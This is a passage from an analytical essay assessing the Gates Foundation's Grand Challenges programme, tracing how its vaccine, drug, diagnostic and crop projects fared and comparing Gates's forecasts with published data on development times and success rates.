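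In 2023 Gates gave Young's consortium credit for the TB Drug Accelerator, a partnership that links research institutions and drug companies. That credit looks a little generous, because the foundation began the Accelerator in 2007, only months after the first scans. The foundation's earlier description, that the new view of the disease was helping to inform the Accelerator's research, is easier to defend. The Accelerator aimed to develop within ten years a three-drug combination that would cut treatment to one month, and it received $20 million towards this in 2012. In October 2023 Gates was still describing standard treatment as six months of four antibiotics.

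Rafi Ahmed, an immunologist at Emory University, had a more straightforward scientific success. T cells, which kill infected cells, gradually stop working during long infections with viruses such as HIV and hepatitis C. Ahmed's team found that these exhausted T cells develop "inhibitory receptors", molecules that restrain them and protect them from damage. A drug that blocked the receptors might get the cells working again, and the programme had asked for this kind of immunological treatment for chronic infections.

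T cells also attack tumours, however, and the cancer market attracted funding. The Deccan Herald reported that by 2010 the drug companies Genentech and Bristol-Myers Squibb, as well as the NIH, were offering Ahmed funding. Ahmed said he could not have put his team together without Gates. Drugs that block inhibitory receptors have since become standard treatment for several cancers, but there is still no cure of this kind for HIV or hepatitis B. The grant deserves only a small part of the credit for the cancer drugs, because companies were already developing some of them when it began. It is hard to know what colour the project should get on the foundation's own terms.

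### Engineered immunity and vectored vaccines

David Baltimore of the California Institute of Technology had the most radical plan in the portfolio. He wanted to take a person's blood stem cells and add genes that would turn them into antibody-producing B cells programmed to attack HIV. His laboratory had reprogrammed T cells in a similar way in 2002, but B cells proved harder. The virus that carried the genes could not hold enough DNA to make the cells produce large amounts of antibody, according to the Gates Foundation's *Engineering Immunity Against HIV and Other Dangerous Pathogens* (2016). The method would also have been difficult to use in rural Africa, where collecting bone marrow was impractical.

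By late 2007, almost three years of the grant had passed without a usable vaccine in sight. Alejandro Balazs, a new researcher in the laboratory, then persuaded Baltimore to drop the B cells and suggested using a different harmless virus to carry finished antibody genes into the body. The team later realised it could inject the virus straight into muscle, which would then release antibodies into the blood. By 2010 a single injection had protected mice with human-like immune systems from HIV, and an injected mouse was still making protective amounts of antibody a year and a half later. Baltimore said he had at first disliked the programme's milestones and progress reports, but they pushed him towards a product.

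This is the best case for targeted science among the seven projects, since the funder's demands improved the research. Its weakness is that Philip Johnson at the University of Pennsylvania had already been working on much the same idea since 2002. Baltimore's laboratory learned of his work only in 2009, when Johnson's team reported that the approach protected monkeys from a virus related to HIV. The $13.9 million grant therefore paid for a second version of an existing approach, with better antibodies and a better carrier virus. Johnson's version entered a small British trial in 2014, and Baltimore's was due to follow in 2016. Such early trials test whether the injection is safe and whether people's muscles make enough antibody. Nobody has yet shown that it prevents HIV infection in people.

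Adrian Hill of the University of Oxford also used harmless viruses as carriers, but for a more conventional purpose. A vectored vaccine delivers genes from a disease-causing organism, here the malaria parasite, so that the body makes some of the parasite's proteins and learns to attack them. Hill had wanted to make a malaria vaccine since visiting a hospital in The Gambia as a young geneticist in the late 1980s, according to the Gates Foundation's *Enhancing the Immunogenicity and Efficacy of Vectored Vaccines* (2016). His grant was to make vectored vaccines provoke stronger immune responses.

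It partly worked. The Jenner Institute, which Hill directs at Oxford, got its most promising early results from a disabled chimpanzee adenovirus, a type of cold virus. *Progress with viral vectored malaria vaccines* (Ewer, Sierra-Davidson and colleagues, 2015) described giving this virus first and then a weakened relative of the smallpox virus. This was one of very few approaches that gave significant protection to volunteers deliberately infected with malaria. But the protection was only partial, and no vectored malaria vaccine has come into general use.

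Hill eventually helped to design a successful malaria vaccine, R21, which consists of protein particles with an added immune stimulant and uses no carrier virus. According to the Jenner Institute's *Adrian Hill*, it was highly effective in trials in Britain and Africa, and African health services began giving it to children in 2024. Hill (2024), in *Q&A*, noted that until three years earlier nobody had developed a vaccine against any parasitic disease, and that there were now two against malaria. R21 is hard to count as a success for the programme because the grant was for a different kind of vaccine, though the money may have helped to keep a strong malaria group together.

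### The vitamin A banana

Ugandans eat more than a kilogram of bananas a day on average, and the fruit contains too little vitamin A, vitamin E and iron. James Dale of the Queensland University of Technology proposed to modify Ugandan bananas to supply at least the full daily requirement of all three, according to the Gates Foundation's *Development of Bananas with Optimised Bioavailable Micronutrients*. By 2010 he had raised the vitamin A content and was working on the iron, and the foundation had agreed to pay for field trials in Uganda.

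The plant this work produced is a vitamin A banana. Its flesh is visibly orange from provitamin A, which the body turns into vitamin A. National Geographic described Wilberforce Tushemereirwe, the director of Uganda's national agricultural laboratories, holding the banana, and called it the product of 20 years and millions of dollars. The plant science has succeeded for one of the three original nutrients. Ugandan farmers do not yet grow the banana in any quantity, so it cannot have done much for the children it was meant to help.

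The Gates Foundation now says it had to broaden its banana strategy from adding nutrients to protecting the plant itself, because diseases are destroying banana farms. Scientists in Indonesia are studying wild bananas, some of which have evolved resistance, and the foundation hopes to use them to breed a hardier banana for small farms in Africa.

### The dates, and Gates's prediction for 2019

The table gives the main dates for the seven projects, with the years since the 2005 grants in brackets. "None" applies only to a project's original purpose, so cancer drugs do not count for Ahmed's work.

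| Project | Grant | Proof of concept | First strong human or field evidence | Use at scale by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wolbachia* against dengue | 2005 | 2008 (3) | 2011 for spread among wild mosquitoes (6); 2021 for fewer dengue cases (16) | Partial; releases have reached over 5 million people |
| Gene drives against malaria mosquitoes | 2005 | 2011, in cages (6) | None | None |
| Drugs for latent tuberculosis | 2005 | None | None | None |
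| Reviving exhausted T cells | 2005 | By 2010 (5) | None | None |
| Engineered immunity to HIV | 2005 | By 2010, in mice (5) | None | None |
| Vectored malaria vaccines | 2005 | By 2015, in volunteers (10) | Partial protection only | None; R21 is a different type |
| Vitamin A banana | 2005 | By 2010 (5) | None for health | None known |

Five of the seven teams had proof of concept within about six years, slightly longer than the grants were meant to last. If the programme had promised only convincing laboratory results by 2011, most of these projects would have been more or less on time. Nearly all of the delays are in the last two columns.

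Gates's 2014 target amounted to about nine projects in use and saving lives by October 2019. Of the seven here, only *Wolbachia* could count towards that total, and only on a generous reading. O'Neill's team was releasing mosquitoes in several countries by then, but it was still uncertain whether the mosquitoes were saving lives, because the first randomised evidence that they prevent dengue came out in 2021.

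The prediction almost certainly failed by a wide margin. For it to have come true, at least eight of the other 37 projects would have had to be in use and saving lives by 2019. Some of them may have made a contribution that attracted no attention, but eight life-saving products would be very hard to miss. The foundation would also have had good reason to publicise them, as it has repeatedly done with O'Neill's mosquitoes.

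Moving the deadline for Gates's 2014 forecast to late 2026 makes surprisingly little difference. The evidence for *Wolbachia* is now much better, so it has gone from a doubtful success to a fairly secure one, but none of the other six has succeeded. Gates's looser forecast in 2010, that some projects would be saving lives in about ten years, was more accurate, since he was roughly right about the date for one project. His mistake in 2014 was to expect the rest of the green group to keep up with the fastest.

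### Planned and unplanned benefits

Only *Wolbachia* has given patients the benefit its grant was for, though the mechanism was a surprise. It also protected against chikungunya, although the original plan was to target dengue. Young's team set out to find drugs and produced a better understanding of tuberculosis and a way to watch drugs work inside the lung. Ahmed's research on chronic infections attracted companies that wanted to treat cancer.

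The largest unplanned benefit may have come from Hill's field. The Oxford–AstraZeneca Covid vaccine used a disabled chimpanzee adenovirus, the kind of carrier that his group had spent years testing against malaria. Here too, the programme was one of several contributors. The Jenner Institute credits the Italian company Okairos and, before it, Hildegund Ertl, James Wilson and their colleagues in Philadelphia. Wilson's laboratory also spent a week training Balazs and other members of Baltimore's team to use the carrier virus that rescued their HIV project. So work that the programme had not paid for was important to at least three of its grants, including the one helped by CRISPR.

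The banana project left Uganda with some scientific capacity, although the programme had deliberately excluded building capacity from its aims. Uganda's government had insisted that Ugandan scientists do the work on Ugandan bananas, so Dale identified the useful DNA in Australia and sent it to Uganda's national laboratories to be inserted into the plants.

Unplanned benefits like these are real, but they are a weak defence of a targeted programme. Nobody specified them in advance, so a sympathetic historian can keep adding to the list without having to count any failures. Basic research chosen by the scientists themselves would also have produced unplanned benefits. Targeting was supposed to add the named result, and so far it has done so in one of seven of the better-known cases.

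Buchsbaum came to put less weight on the products. In *Reflecting Back on a Grand Decade of Innovation* (2018), he wrote that the growing network of funders using the Grand Challenges model, and the extra money it brought to innovators, might prove more valuable than the innovations. His examples of success in vaccines were two companies that the foundation had backed with later grants. One helps clinics track their vaccine supplies, and the other monitors vaccine refrigerators, which the original programme aimed to make unnecessary.

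## Why did working science so often fail to become a product?

Eight of the 44 teams shared just over $50 million to develop childhood vaccines that needed no refrigerator or no needle. By 2010 several had techniques that worked in animals, but few went on to development, according to Buchsbaum's grading. Three of the projects stopped at different points, for different reasons.

### Spores, powder and nose drops

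Abraham Sonenshein, a microbiologist at Tufts University, wanted to use spores of *Bacillus subtilis*, a harmless soil bacterium, to carry vaccines. In bad conditions, the bacterium forms dormant spores that survive extreme heat and acid. According to Grand Challenges' *Bacterial Spores as Vaccine Delivery Systems*, his targets were diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. He planned to engineer the bacterium to make an antigen, turn it into spores and ship them unrefrigerated. A child would swallow the spores in a drink, and they would become active again in the gut and display the antigen to the immune system.

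"Almost every aspect of that plan turned out not to work," Sonenshein said in Tufts Now's *Rough and Ready Vaccine* (2011). The spores did not revive well in the gut, so his team instead put the antigen on the surface of the spores and gave the spores as nose drops. This protected mice against tetanus, as did freeze-dried bacteria that had never formed spores, and both stayed potent for a year at more than 38°C. The rotavirus vaccine protected mice only as spores with an additive to strengthen the immune response.

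At the start, Sonenshein predicted in Tufts Journal's *Global docs* that the first human trial could be under way in five years. His $4 million grant ended before any trial began. American regulators required more safety studies first, and he needed new funders and a manufacturer to continue. By 2010 he was considering switching to vaccines for farm animals. Tufts University's *Spore Vaccine for Rotavirus* lists a 2017 patent and suggests both human and animal uses.

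Robert Sievers, a chemist at the University of Colorado, got further with a measles vaccine that children could inhale. The usual vaccine is a weakened live virus in a freeze-dried pellet. A health worker has to dissolve the pellet, keep the liquid on ice and throw away whatever is left after a few hours. Sievers mixed liquid vaccine with carbon dioxide under high pressure, which made it fizz into droplets, and dried them with nitrogen. The particles were about the size of a red blood cell, small enough to reach the lungs. The first sugar he used to protect the vaccine failed, and so did an inhaler based on a goose call. He replaced the inhaler with a rubber bulb that puffs the powder into a mask.

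Grand Challenges' *Needle-Free Delivery of Stable, Respirable Powder Vaccine* (2016) reports that the powder protected monkeys that researchers exposed to measles more than a year later. A trial in 60 adults in Pune, India, found it safe. Nobody has shown that it protects children, and Sievers estimated that the next trials would cost at least $3 million over three years, a small sum compared with his grant of about $20 million. Buchsbaum said Sievers had "done everything right," but the foundation had told Sievers in late 2009, before the Pune trial, that it would not pay for efficacy trials. The Serum Institute of India, which had supplied the vaccine, had no plans to pay for them either, and the medical products company Becton-Dickinson dropped the inhaler it had been developing.

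James Baker's team at Michigan made the nose drops that Gates praised in 2010. They blended soybean oil, alcohol, water and detergent into a nanoemulsion, a mixture with droplets less than 400 billionths of a metre across. The droplets act as an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response to an antigen. They probably carry the antigen into the cells lining the nose, where immune cells pick it up, although the details are unclear. Grand Challenges' *Nanoemulsions as Adjuvants for Nasal-Spray Vaccines* (2016) reports that by 2007 a hepatitis B version had produced about as many antibodies in mice as the injected vaccine. The nasal version still worked after six months at 25°C or six weeks at 40°C.

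The programme's staff had suggested hepatitis B to Baker as a proof of concept. An injected vaccine already existed, so he could easily compare his own with it. But companies therefore had little reason to pay for a new one, as the staff realised once Baker had made it. His company, NanoBio, turned to respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which infects the lungs and had no vaccine at the time. The drug company Merck bought the rights to that work in 2014. By then, Baker's method had passed a safety trial in people as part of a flu vaccine, but nobody had planned or funded an efficacy trial of the RSV version.

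### Why one heat-stable vaccine saves little

A clinic that stocks a dozen vaccines needs a refrigerator if even one of them has to stay cold. Most of the benefit of heat-stable vaccines therefore comes only when every vaccine in the clinic can be stored without refrigeration. *Achieving the full health impact of vaccines* (Rao 2014), an internal analysis for the Gates Foundation, estimated how much this matters for routine immunisation in the poorer countries where the alliance Gavi helps to pay for vaccines.

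| | Two heat-stable vaccines | All routine vaccines heat-stable |
|---|---|---|
| Less refrigeration at clinics | $6–8 million a year | $92 million a year |
| Less refrigeration higher in the system | About $1 million | $15 million |
| Less waste | $5–15 million | $16–42 million |
| Total | $12–24 million | $122–149 million |

Even the larger total was only 3 to 4 percent of the projected cost of immunisation in 2020, because most of that cost is the vaccines themselves. Rao calculated that clinics could do without refrigerators only if vaccines survived for more than two months outside the cold, and that the whole cold chain could be removed only if they survived for more than 12. Sonenshein's dried bacteria would have met the 12-month limit, since Tufts University describes them as stable for at least 17 months at 45°C. Baker's hepatitis B vaccine would have met the two-month limit in a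 mild climate but not at 40°C.

Rao estimated that making six vaccines heat-stable, with two manufacturers for each, would cost roughly $400–600 million. The work would take at least ten years and carry a very high risk of failure. If it succeeded, the savings could repay the investment in about three to five years, not counting higher manufacturing costs. The economic case against heat-stable vaccines therefore depends mostly on the risk of failure and the long development time. By contrast, countries could double the number of clinics with refrigerators for $35–60 million a year, using equipment they could already buy.

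*Evaluating the value proposition for improving vaccine thermostability to increase vaccine impact* (Karp, Lans and colleagues, 2015) presented the foundation's analysis in the journal *Vaccine*. According to Devex's *Cautious optimism*, the foundation's researchers concluded that a major effort on heat stability was hard to justify for the time being. The recent investment in it had brought no product to market, and they expected better refrigeration and supply systems to achieve more in the near term.

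The MSF Access Campaign, part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, disagreed. It promoted a simulation of Benin, India and Niger in which heat-stable versions of existing vaccines saved money. Unlike Rao's totals, the simulation counted the medical costs of the infections that better vaccination would prevent. This is a serious objection to Rao's totals, since the purpose of immunisation is to prevent illness. The simulation also included scenarios in which the vaccines cost two or three times as much. But it assumed the vaccines were already finished, and the programme's teams were stuck because nobody would pay to finish theirs.

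### The fault in the challenge

Buchsbaum blamed the wording of the foundation's own challenge rather than the scientists' work. He said the challenge had "focused only on the scientific barriers" and had given too little weight to regulation and commerce.

This verdict is candid and mostly fair. The arithmetic about refrigerators required no scientific discovery, so the foundation could have done a rough version before it awarded the grants. Rao finished his version almost nine years after the awards. He also gave three reasons why the science had been hard to turn into products: nobody had designed the work around the conditions in which health workers would use particular vaccines, analysed the value of each improvement from start to finish, or paid enough attention to what would motivate manufacturers.

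The board had seen part of the problem and asked for methods that would work for any vaccine. Such a method could in principle have made refrigeration unnecessary for all of them, but regulators approve each product separately. A company that dries its measles vaccine in a new way has to show that the new version is as safe and effective as the old one, and then another company has to do the same for polio. Rao's estimate of six vaccines with two manufacturers each amounts to twelve development projects. Most of the companies already sold a refrigerated version, so a successful new version would mainly have replaced their own sales.

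The programme also considered cost, requiring grant holders to keep the price no higher than that of the injected vaccine. Sievers expected to meet this condition at about 27 cents a dose. A low price helps the buyer but makes the product less attractive to the manufacturer, who still has to recover the cost of trials and a factory.

Buchsbaum was perhaps too generous about the science. Sievers had a vaccine ready for trials in children, but Sonenshein had protected only mice, and many vaccines that work in mice fail in people. It is too simple to say that commerce held back three working vaccines. More money would have allowed the researchers to find out whether their vaccines worked.

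### The portable laboratory

The programme also had trouble turning diagnostic research into a product. It gave several teams about $15 million to build a handheld, battery-powered laboratory for health workers. According to the Deccan Herald, the device was meant to split a drop of blood into a dozen parts and test them within 30 minutes for infections including flu, malaria, typhoid, dengue and measles. The foundation did not renew the grant in 2010.

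By then the foundation was already trying again. Buchsbaum described a new call for diagnostics in 2009 and a Canadian one in 2010, which together drew more than 1,000 proposals. He valued the proposals partly as a survey of the field, because they included unpublished academic data and companies' private ideas. The foundation had learned to use a call for proposals to find out what was possible. Doing this would also have been useful before it committed $15 million to one design.

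Gates acknowledged in 2014 that a quick diagnosis may not help much if the clinic cannot treat the patient. Similarly, a heat-stable measles vaccine saves little if the clinic still needs a refrigerator for polio vaccine. In both cases the programme had asked for one part of a system, and the value of that part depended on the others. The portable diagnostic laboratory was probably the harder engineering problem because it had to combine a dozen tests in one cheap machine, whereas the vaccine teams could start with vaccines that already worked.

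### Who controls each step

Since the programme ended, the foundation has supported microarray patches, a different way to vaccinate without a needle. Each patch is small and covered with hundreds or thousands of tiny points that deliver dry vaccine into the skin. Two companies, Micron Biomedical and Vaxxas, are developing patches against measles and rubella. *Accelerating the Development of Measles and Rubella Microarray Patches* (Hasso-Agopsowicz, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2022) describes what it would take to get them into use. Most new vaccines for poor countries have to take roughly the same route, so the paper is also a good general guide to turning research into a product.

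| Step | Who controls it | What it involves for the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept in animals | Research team and funder | An immune response to both vaccines |
| Small human trials | Developer, funder, regulator and vaccine supplier | Tests of safety and antibodies in adults, then toddlers, then infants |
| Pilot factory | Manufacturer and whoever will risk the money | $20–40 million and two to three years |
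| Large trial | Developer, funder and regulator | At least 3,000 children, with patches from the pilot factory |
| Licence | National regulator | About a year of review |
| Prequalification | WHO | Required before Gavi will pay |
| Finance and purchase | Gavi, UNICEF (the UN children's fund) and governments | An agreed price and an estimate of demand |
| Use in clinics | Health ministries and health workers | Training, storage rules and a choice between patch and needle |

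A university team with a Grand Challenges grant controlled little beyond the first row. It could start on the second only with help. Sievers got that help by persuading the Serum Institute to join after several other vaccine makers had turned him down. From the pilot factory onwards, the decisions belong to organisations with other products to think about.

These organisations also tend to wait for one another. A manufacturer does not want to build a factory until it knows how many patches countries will buy. Countries cannot easily say until they know the price, which depends partly on the size of the factory. The patch companies also need a supply of vaccine, and when Hasso-Agopsowicz and colleagues wrote, only two measles-rubella vaccines had WHO approval. The Serum Institute makes one of them and supplied it for the early trials. If a patch company had to change supplier late in development,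 it would lose another two to five years.

### Science, regulation, money and delivery

Some of the delays came from gaps in scientific knowledge. Sonenshein could not have known without trying that his spores would fail to revive in the gut, and Sievers had to test sugars until he found one that protected the virus. Both solved these problems within their five-year grants. The patches pose a harder problem, because the measles virus is too large to pass through the filters that manufacturers use to sterilise most vaccines, and heat or radiation would destroy it. The companies therefore have to keep germs out during manufacture. The difficulty is also partly regulatory, because regulators have not settled how sterile the patches must be.

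Trials and regulation held up Sievers more than chemistry did. Three years passed between his company's first application to the Indian authorities and the analysis of results from just 60 adults, though that included the time needed to run the trial. The Deccan Herald reported more generally that trials in poor countries had become slower and more expensive as ethical standards improved. Few people would want to remove that delay. Political opposition slowed the programme's cassava project, because Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed field trials in Nigeria and Uganda.

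The patches show most clearly how long funding decisions can delay a product. Hasso-Agopsowicz and colleagues compared two schedules. In the cautious one, funders wait for the results of the mid-sized trials, choose the better patch and only then pay for a pilot factory, so WHO approval comes in 2033 at the earliest. In the faster one, they build the factory while those trials are still running, and approval could come by 2029, four years sooner, with no additional scientific discovery.

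WHO's *PDVAC (virtual) meeting on measles and rubella microarray patches (MR-MAPs)* (2023) reported that funders had waited for proof of concept in people before deciding whether to invest in manufacturing. When good results arrived from infants in The Gambia, there was no factory to make patches for the large trial, which was then about two and a half years away.

A funder who waits for proof is responding to scientific uncertainty, so money and science are not entirely separate causes of failure. If the patches had failed in infants, an early factory would have been largely wasted. Still, waiting looks like the wrong choice here. The pilot factory would cost $20–40 million, and measles killed an estimated 107,500 people in 2023. Preventing even a small share of those deaths for four years would be worth more than the money at risk.

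Delivery problems can make even a finished product useless. HeraldNet reported that commercialising the heat-stable vaccines made no sense when Africa's whole distribution system relied on refrigeration. That reliance would have remained even if Sievers had completed every trial on time. Either the other vaccines had to become heat-stable too, or someone had to find settings where a single heat-stable vaccine was useful, such as a vaccination campaign against one disease.

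### Patches and heat-stable vaccines in 2026

*A measles and rubella vaccine microneedle patch in The Gambia* (*The Lancet*, 2024) reports a trial of Micron's patch, the first in children. The trial included 45 adults, 120 toddlers and 120 infants. According to Clinical Trials Arena, 93 percent of infants who received the patch developed antibodies against measles, compared with 90 percent of those who had the injection. All infants in both groups developed antibodies against rubella. The trial was too small to detect rare side effects, but the immune response is encouraging. Developers expect regulators to accept antibodies as evidence that the patch works, so they should not need to wait for measles outbreaks to prove it.

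Sources disagree about how much has happened since. *Priority implementation research for measles-rubella microarray patches* (Sá Silva, Ko and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the patches had completed phase 2, the mid-sized trials, and should be available by 2030. But *Advances in Drug and Vaccine Delivery for Low- and Middle-Income Healthcare Programs*, a review from December 2025, described Micron as still preparing a phase 2 study and automating its manufacturing. Sá Silva and colleagues may have been counting the Gambian trial, which combined phases 1 and 2. The 2030 estimate looks optimistic. Even the faster schedule allowed four years from the start of the large trial to WHO approval, so a trial that began in early 2027 would lead to approval in about 2031.

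Early patches will probably be scarce and cost more than injections. They will not eliminate the need for refrigerators either. In tests, Vaxxas's patch lost little potency after nine months at 25°C, but at 37°C the company reported results for only 14 days. Fourteen days is long enough for a health worker to carry patches to a remote village, but much shorter than a clinic without a refrigerator would need.

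Progress on heat-stable injections has been slower. In August 2026, Gavi's *Fridge-free vaccine passes first human trial, raising hopes for the hardest-to-reach* described a British trial of a tetanus and diphtheria vaccine that stays stable for up to two years at 30°C. The developers dried a licensed vaccine with trehalose, a sugar that protects some desert plants as they dry out. Sixty healthy adults, the same number as in Sievers's trial more than a decade earlier, received either this version or one of two standard vaccines, and immune responses were similar across the groups. The vaccine still needs a needle, and nobody yet knows whether it can survive the higher temperatures common in many poor countries.

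Gavi's *Advancing heat-stable vaccines* (2026) lists certain vaccines against human papillomavirus, meningitis and typhoid that health workers may keep out of the refrigerator, at up to 40°C, for at least three days just before use. But it describes vaccines that can be stored at any outdoor temperature as "not yet technically feasible". Unknown science therefore still helps explain why no such product exists, along with the cost of trials and the refrigerators.

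One manufacturer brought a highly heat-stable rotavirus vaccine to market, but few health services adopted it. It came as a powder that health workers had to mix with liquid and use within six hours, while competing vaccines were ready to give. It was approved for storage outside the refrigerator for up to 30 days at 25°C, but many clinics are hotter than that, so they still had to keep it cool.

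Gavi and its partners, including the Gates Foundation, also asked immunisation officials and advisers in 33 countries what they would give up for better heat stability. Most would pay 20 percent more to avoid the ultra-cold freezers that some Ebola and Covid vaccines need. Only 54 percent would pay that much for an ordinary refrigerated vaccine that could withstand 30 days at 37°C. For future vaccines, the countries preferred a product that is normally refrigerated but can withstand heat for that long.

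## Could the delay have been predicted?

Trials, licensing and manufacturing had delayed vaccines long before the programme began, and by 2003 researchers had published several estimates of how long the whole process took. A forecaster who used them would have expected no new vaccines in use by 2010 and perhaps a few by 2015. It was harder to predict how many projects would succeed, because the available estimates of the success rate ranged from about 5 percent to 22 percent.

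### What was in print by 2003

The most useful evidence was *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, published on 15 April 2003, two weeks before the board asked scientists for ideas. It traced 101 articles from six major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983 in which researchers clearly promised a new technology for treating or preventing disease. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 had done well in at least one. Only five were licensed, and only one of those was widely used.

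At the same rates, 44 projects would lead to about two licensed products after some twenty years, with roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would be in extensive use. That is close to what happened. The comparison is rough because the articles already reported a promising result, which many of the programme's teams still had to find, while the teams had millions of dollars and a funder who wanted a product. The study also found that technologies reached human trials about eight times as fast when one of the article's authors worked in industry, but most of the programme's teams were at universities.

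*Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1996 study which estimated that a vaccine project had a 22 percent chance of reaching the market, after ten years of development. Rethink Priorities' *Analyzing the timeline of vaccine research* attributes the success rate to a paper by Struck, who also found that vaccines took 7.6 years to get from the first human trial to launch, which is longer than a Grand Challenges grant lasted.

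Estimates for drugs varied more, because researchers measured from different starting points. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) lists two estimates from the 1990s. DiMasi and colleagues found in 1991 that drugs in the United States took 8.2 years to get from clinical testing to approval. In 1996, Cockburn and Henderson measured from the research that had made each drug possible and reported gaps of 11 to 67 years, with an average of 28.

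Peter Singer, who ran the programme's ethics project, said that health developers had been the first to notice that new drugs and vaccines took about 15 years (NextBillion, *What's Next for the Grand Challenges?*, 2015). The GlaxoSmithKline scientist on the programme's board could presumably have given a similar estimate in 2003.

### Later studies of translation lag

Two studies that researchers now often cite came too late to help predict the delay. In 2008 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues published *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* in *Science*. They found 32 treatments that had become prominent between 1990 and 2004, meaning that at least one study claiming the treatment worked had received 1,000 or more citations. They traced each treatment back to the first article or patent that described it.

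The median gap was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 14 to 44 years, according to the extracts in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. Treatments that held up in later research took a median of 17 years, compared with 44 for those that later studies wholly or partly contradicted. Many of the contradicted claims concerned old substances such as vitamin E, which had been available for decades before anyone reported implausibly large benefits. 17 years is therefore the fairer estimate for a treatment that works.

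*The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post about the study, argued that the citation threshold favoured common and high-profile diseases. The threshold excluded bone marrow transplants, for example, and important antibody drugs for cancer. A bigger limitation for forecasting is that every treatment in the sample had already become prominent. The study shows how long such treatments took, but not how many promising ideas failed.

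Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on these lags in 2011. Health researchers often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Three of the papers arrived at that number, but they measured different parts of the process. One added together other researchers' averages for separate stages. When Morris and colleagues allowed for the range in one of those averages, the total was between 17 and 23 years. They suspected that estimates cluster around 17 partly because limited records and memories make longer lags hard to measure. Only one study followed research all the way into practice.

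These lags are measured from a discovery rather than from the award of a grant, which is when the programme's work began. Some teams, such as Scott O'Neill's, had already made progress by then, while others, such as Douglas Young's tuberculosis team, were still looking for a target. A forecaster could not simply have added 17 years to 2005, but would have had good reason to expect the work to take decades.

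Pronker and colleagues updated the vaccine figures using data on 605 candidates in development between 1998 and 2009. The average vaccine took 10.7 years to go from preclinical work (laboratory and animal tests) to the market, and only 6 percent of candidates reached the market. The 1996 estimate of development time therefore held up well, but the 1996 success rate now looks much too high. Part of the difference in success rates probably comes from how the two studies collected their data.

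### How many of 44 projects should have succeeded?

The most detailed figures on development times and success rates come from the Portfolio-To-Impact model, a spreadsheet that helps funders estimate what a set of health projects will cost and produce. *Funding global health product R&D* (Terry, Yamey and colleagues, 2018) took these figures from records of more than 25,000 candidate products, then adjusted them using published research and interviews. The records run from 2007 to 2014, so nobody could have used them to plan the programme, but they are still a good way to check whether its timetable was realistic.

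The model divides development into preclinical work and three phases of human trials. Broadly, phase 1 tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the product works, and phase 3 tests it in large numbers of people. Each cell in the middle of the table gives the length of a phase and the share of candidates that pass it. The last two columns give the sum of the durations and the product of the success rates.

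| Product | Preclinical | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Total time | Chance of passing every phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vaccine, using a method that has worked before | 3.4 years, 41% | 1.6 years, 68% | 2.2 years, 46% | 2.3 years, 71% | 9.5 years | 9.1% |
| Complex vaccine, needing a new approach | 3.3 years, 41% | 2.0 years, 50% | 3.7 years, 22% | 3.5 years, 64% | 12.5 years | 2.8% |
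| Drug with a new target, disease understood | 2.7 years, 60% | 1.8 years, 52% | 3.4 years, 28% | 3.1 years, 58% | 11.0 years | 5.1% |
| Drug with a new target, disease poorly understood | 2.9 years, 55% | 1.9 years, 57% | 3.5 years, 20% | 2.8 years, 40% | 11.1 years | 2.5% |
| Existing drug for a new use, already known to be safe | Not needed | Not needed | 2.1 years, 46% | 2.1 years, 68% | 4.3 years | 31% |

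Only the existing drug could be finished within five years, because it starts halfway through development. Each of the other products could plausibly pass any one phase but is unlikely to pass all four. A complex vaccine has an even chance of passing phase 1 and a better than even chance of passing phase 3, yet fewer than three in 100 candidates pass every phase.

If all 44 projects had been complex vaccines and had begun preclinical work in mid-2005, about 18 would have entered human trials after 3.3 years. Nine would have passed phase 1 by late 2010, two would have passed phase 2 by mid-2014, and on average 1.2 would have passed phase 3 by the end of 2017. Pronker and colleagues put the regulator's review at about 1.2 years and the approval rate at 85 percent, which would leave one licensed vaccine in early 2019.

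The programme's hardest targets had worse odds. In *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*, Young, Bekele and colleagues (2020) revised the model with Gates Foundation data. For vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, they cut the success rate to 5 percent in phase 2 and 40 percent in phase 3. Each rate is based on only about 10 to 25 data points, but reflects the foundation's own experience. At these rates, the expected number of launches from the 41 HIV vaccine candidates in development in 2017 was about 0.5.

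The next table applies the different success rates to 44 projects. All the vaccine rows except Struck's include the regulator's review.

| Assumption about the 44 projects | In use after 5 years (2010) | After 10 years (2015) | After 15 years (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck's averages for vaccines, from 1996 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All simple vaccines | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| All complex vaccines | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
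| All vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The calculation treats every project as average, so all the surviving projects finish on the same day, although some would finish early and others late. It also optimistically counts a licensed product as one in use, and it assumes that every team had a candidate ready for preclinical work on the first day of its grant, though many did not.

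Even so, every entry for 2010 is zero. Simple vaccines would only just have entered phase 2. None of these figures supports Gates's original hope of several heat-stable vaccines by that year. His revised estimate in December 2010, that some projects would be saving lives in about ten years, fits the table much better. According to Young and colleagues, the foundation had built a model of its own product portfolio that year, including time and risk, with failure rates from more than 3,000 products. That may partly explain why his forecast improved.

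A forecaster in 2003 could have used the figures in Struck's row, which imply that 22 percent of projects would succeed. Gates's estimate of about 20 percent was therefore reasonable by the standards of the time, even if later data make it look high.

His 2014 target of about nine projects in use by October 2019 is harder to defend. If all nine projects then on a path to development had been simple vaccines entering phase 1 in October 2014, the model would predict that two would pass phase 3, in late 2020.

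The actual result, one project in partial use after more than twenty years, is closest to the row for complex vaccines, but one result is weak evidence for any row. If 44 complex vaccines each had an independent chance of success, there would still be about a 34 percent chance that none would be ready by 2020. The one success was also a mosquito, and the model predicts unusual products poorly. Young and colleagues added a category for insect control, mostly pesticides and bed nets, in which 57 percent of projects succeed within three years. At that rate, two of the four genetic projects on insects should have been ready by 2008, but O'Neill's mosquitoes did not reach their first field trial until 2011, and gene drives have not had one yet.

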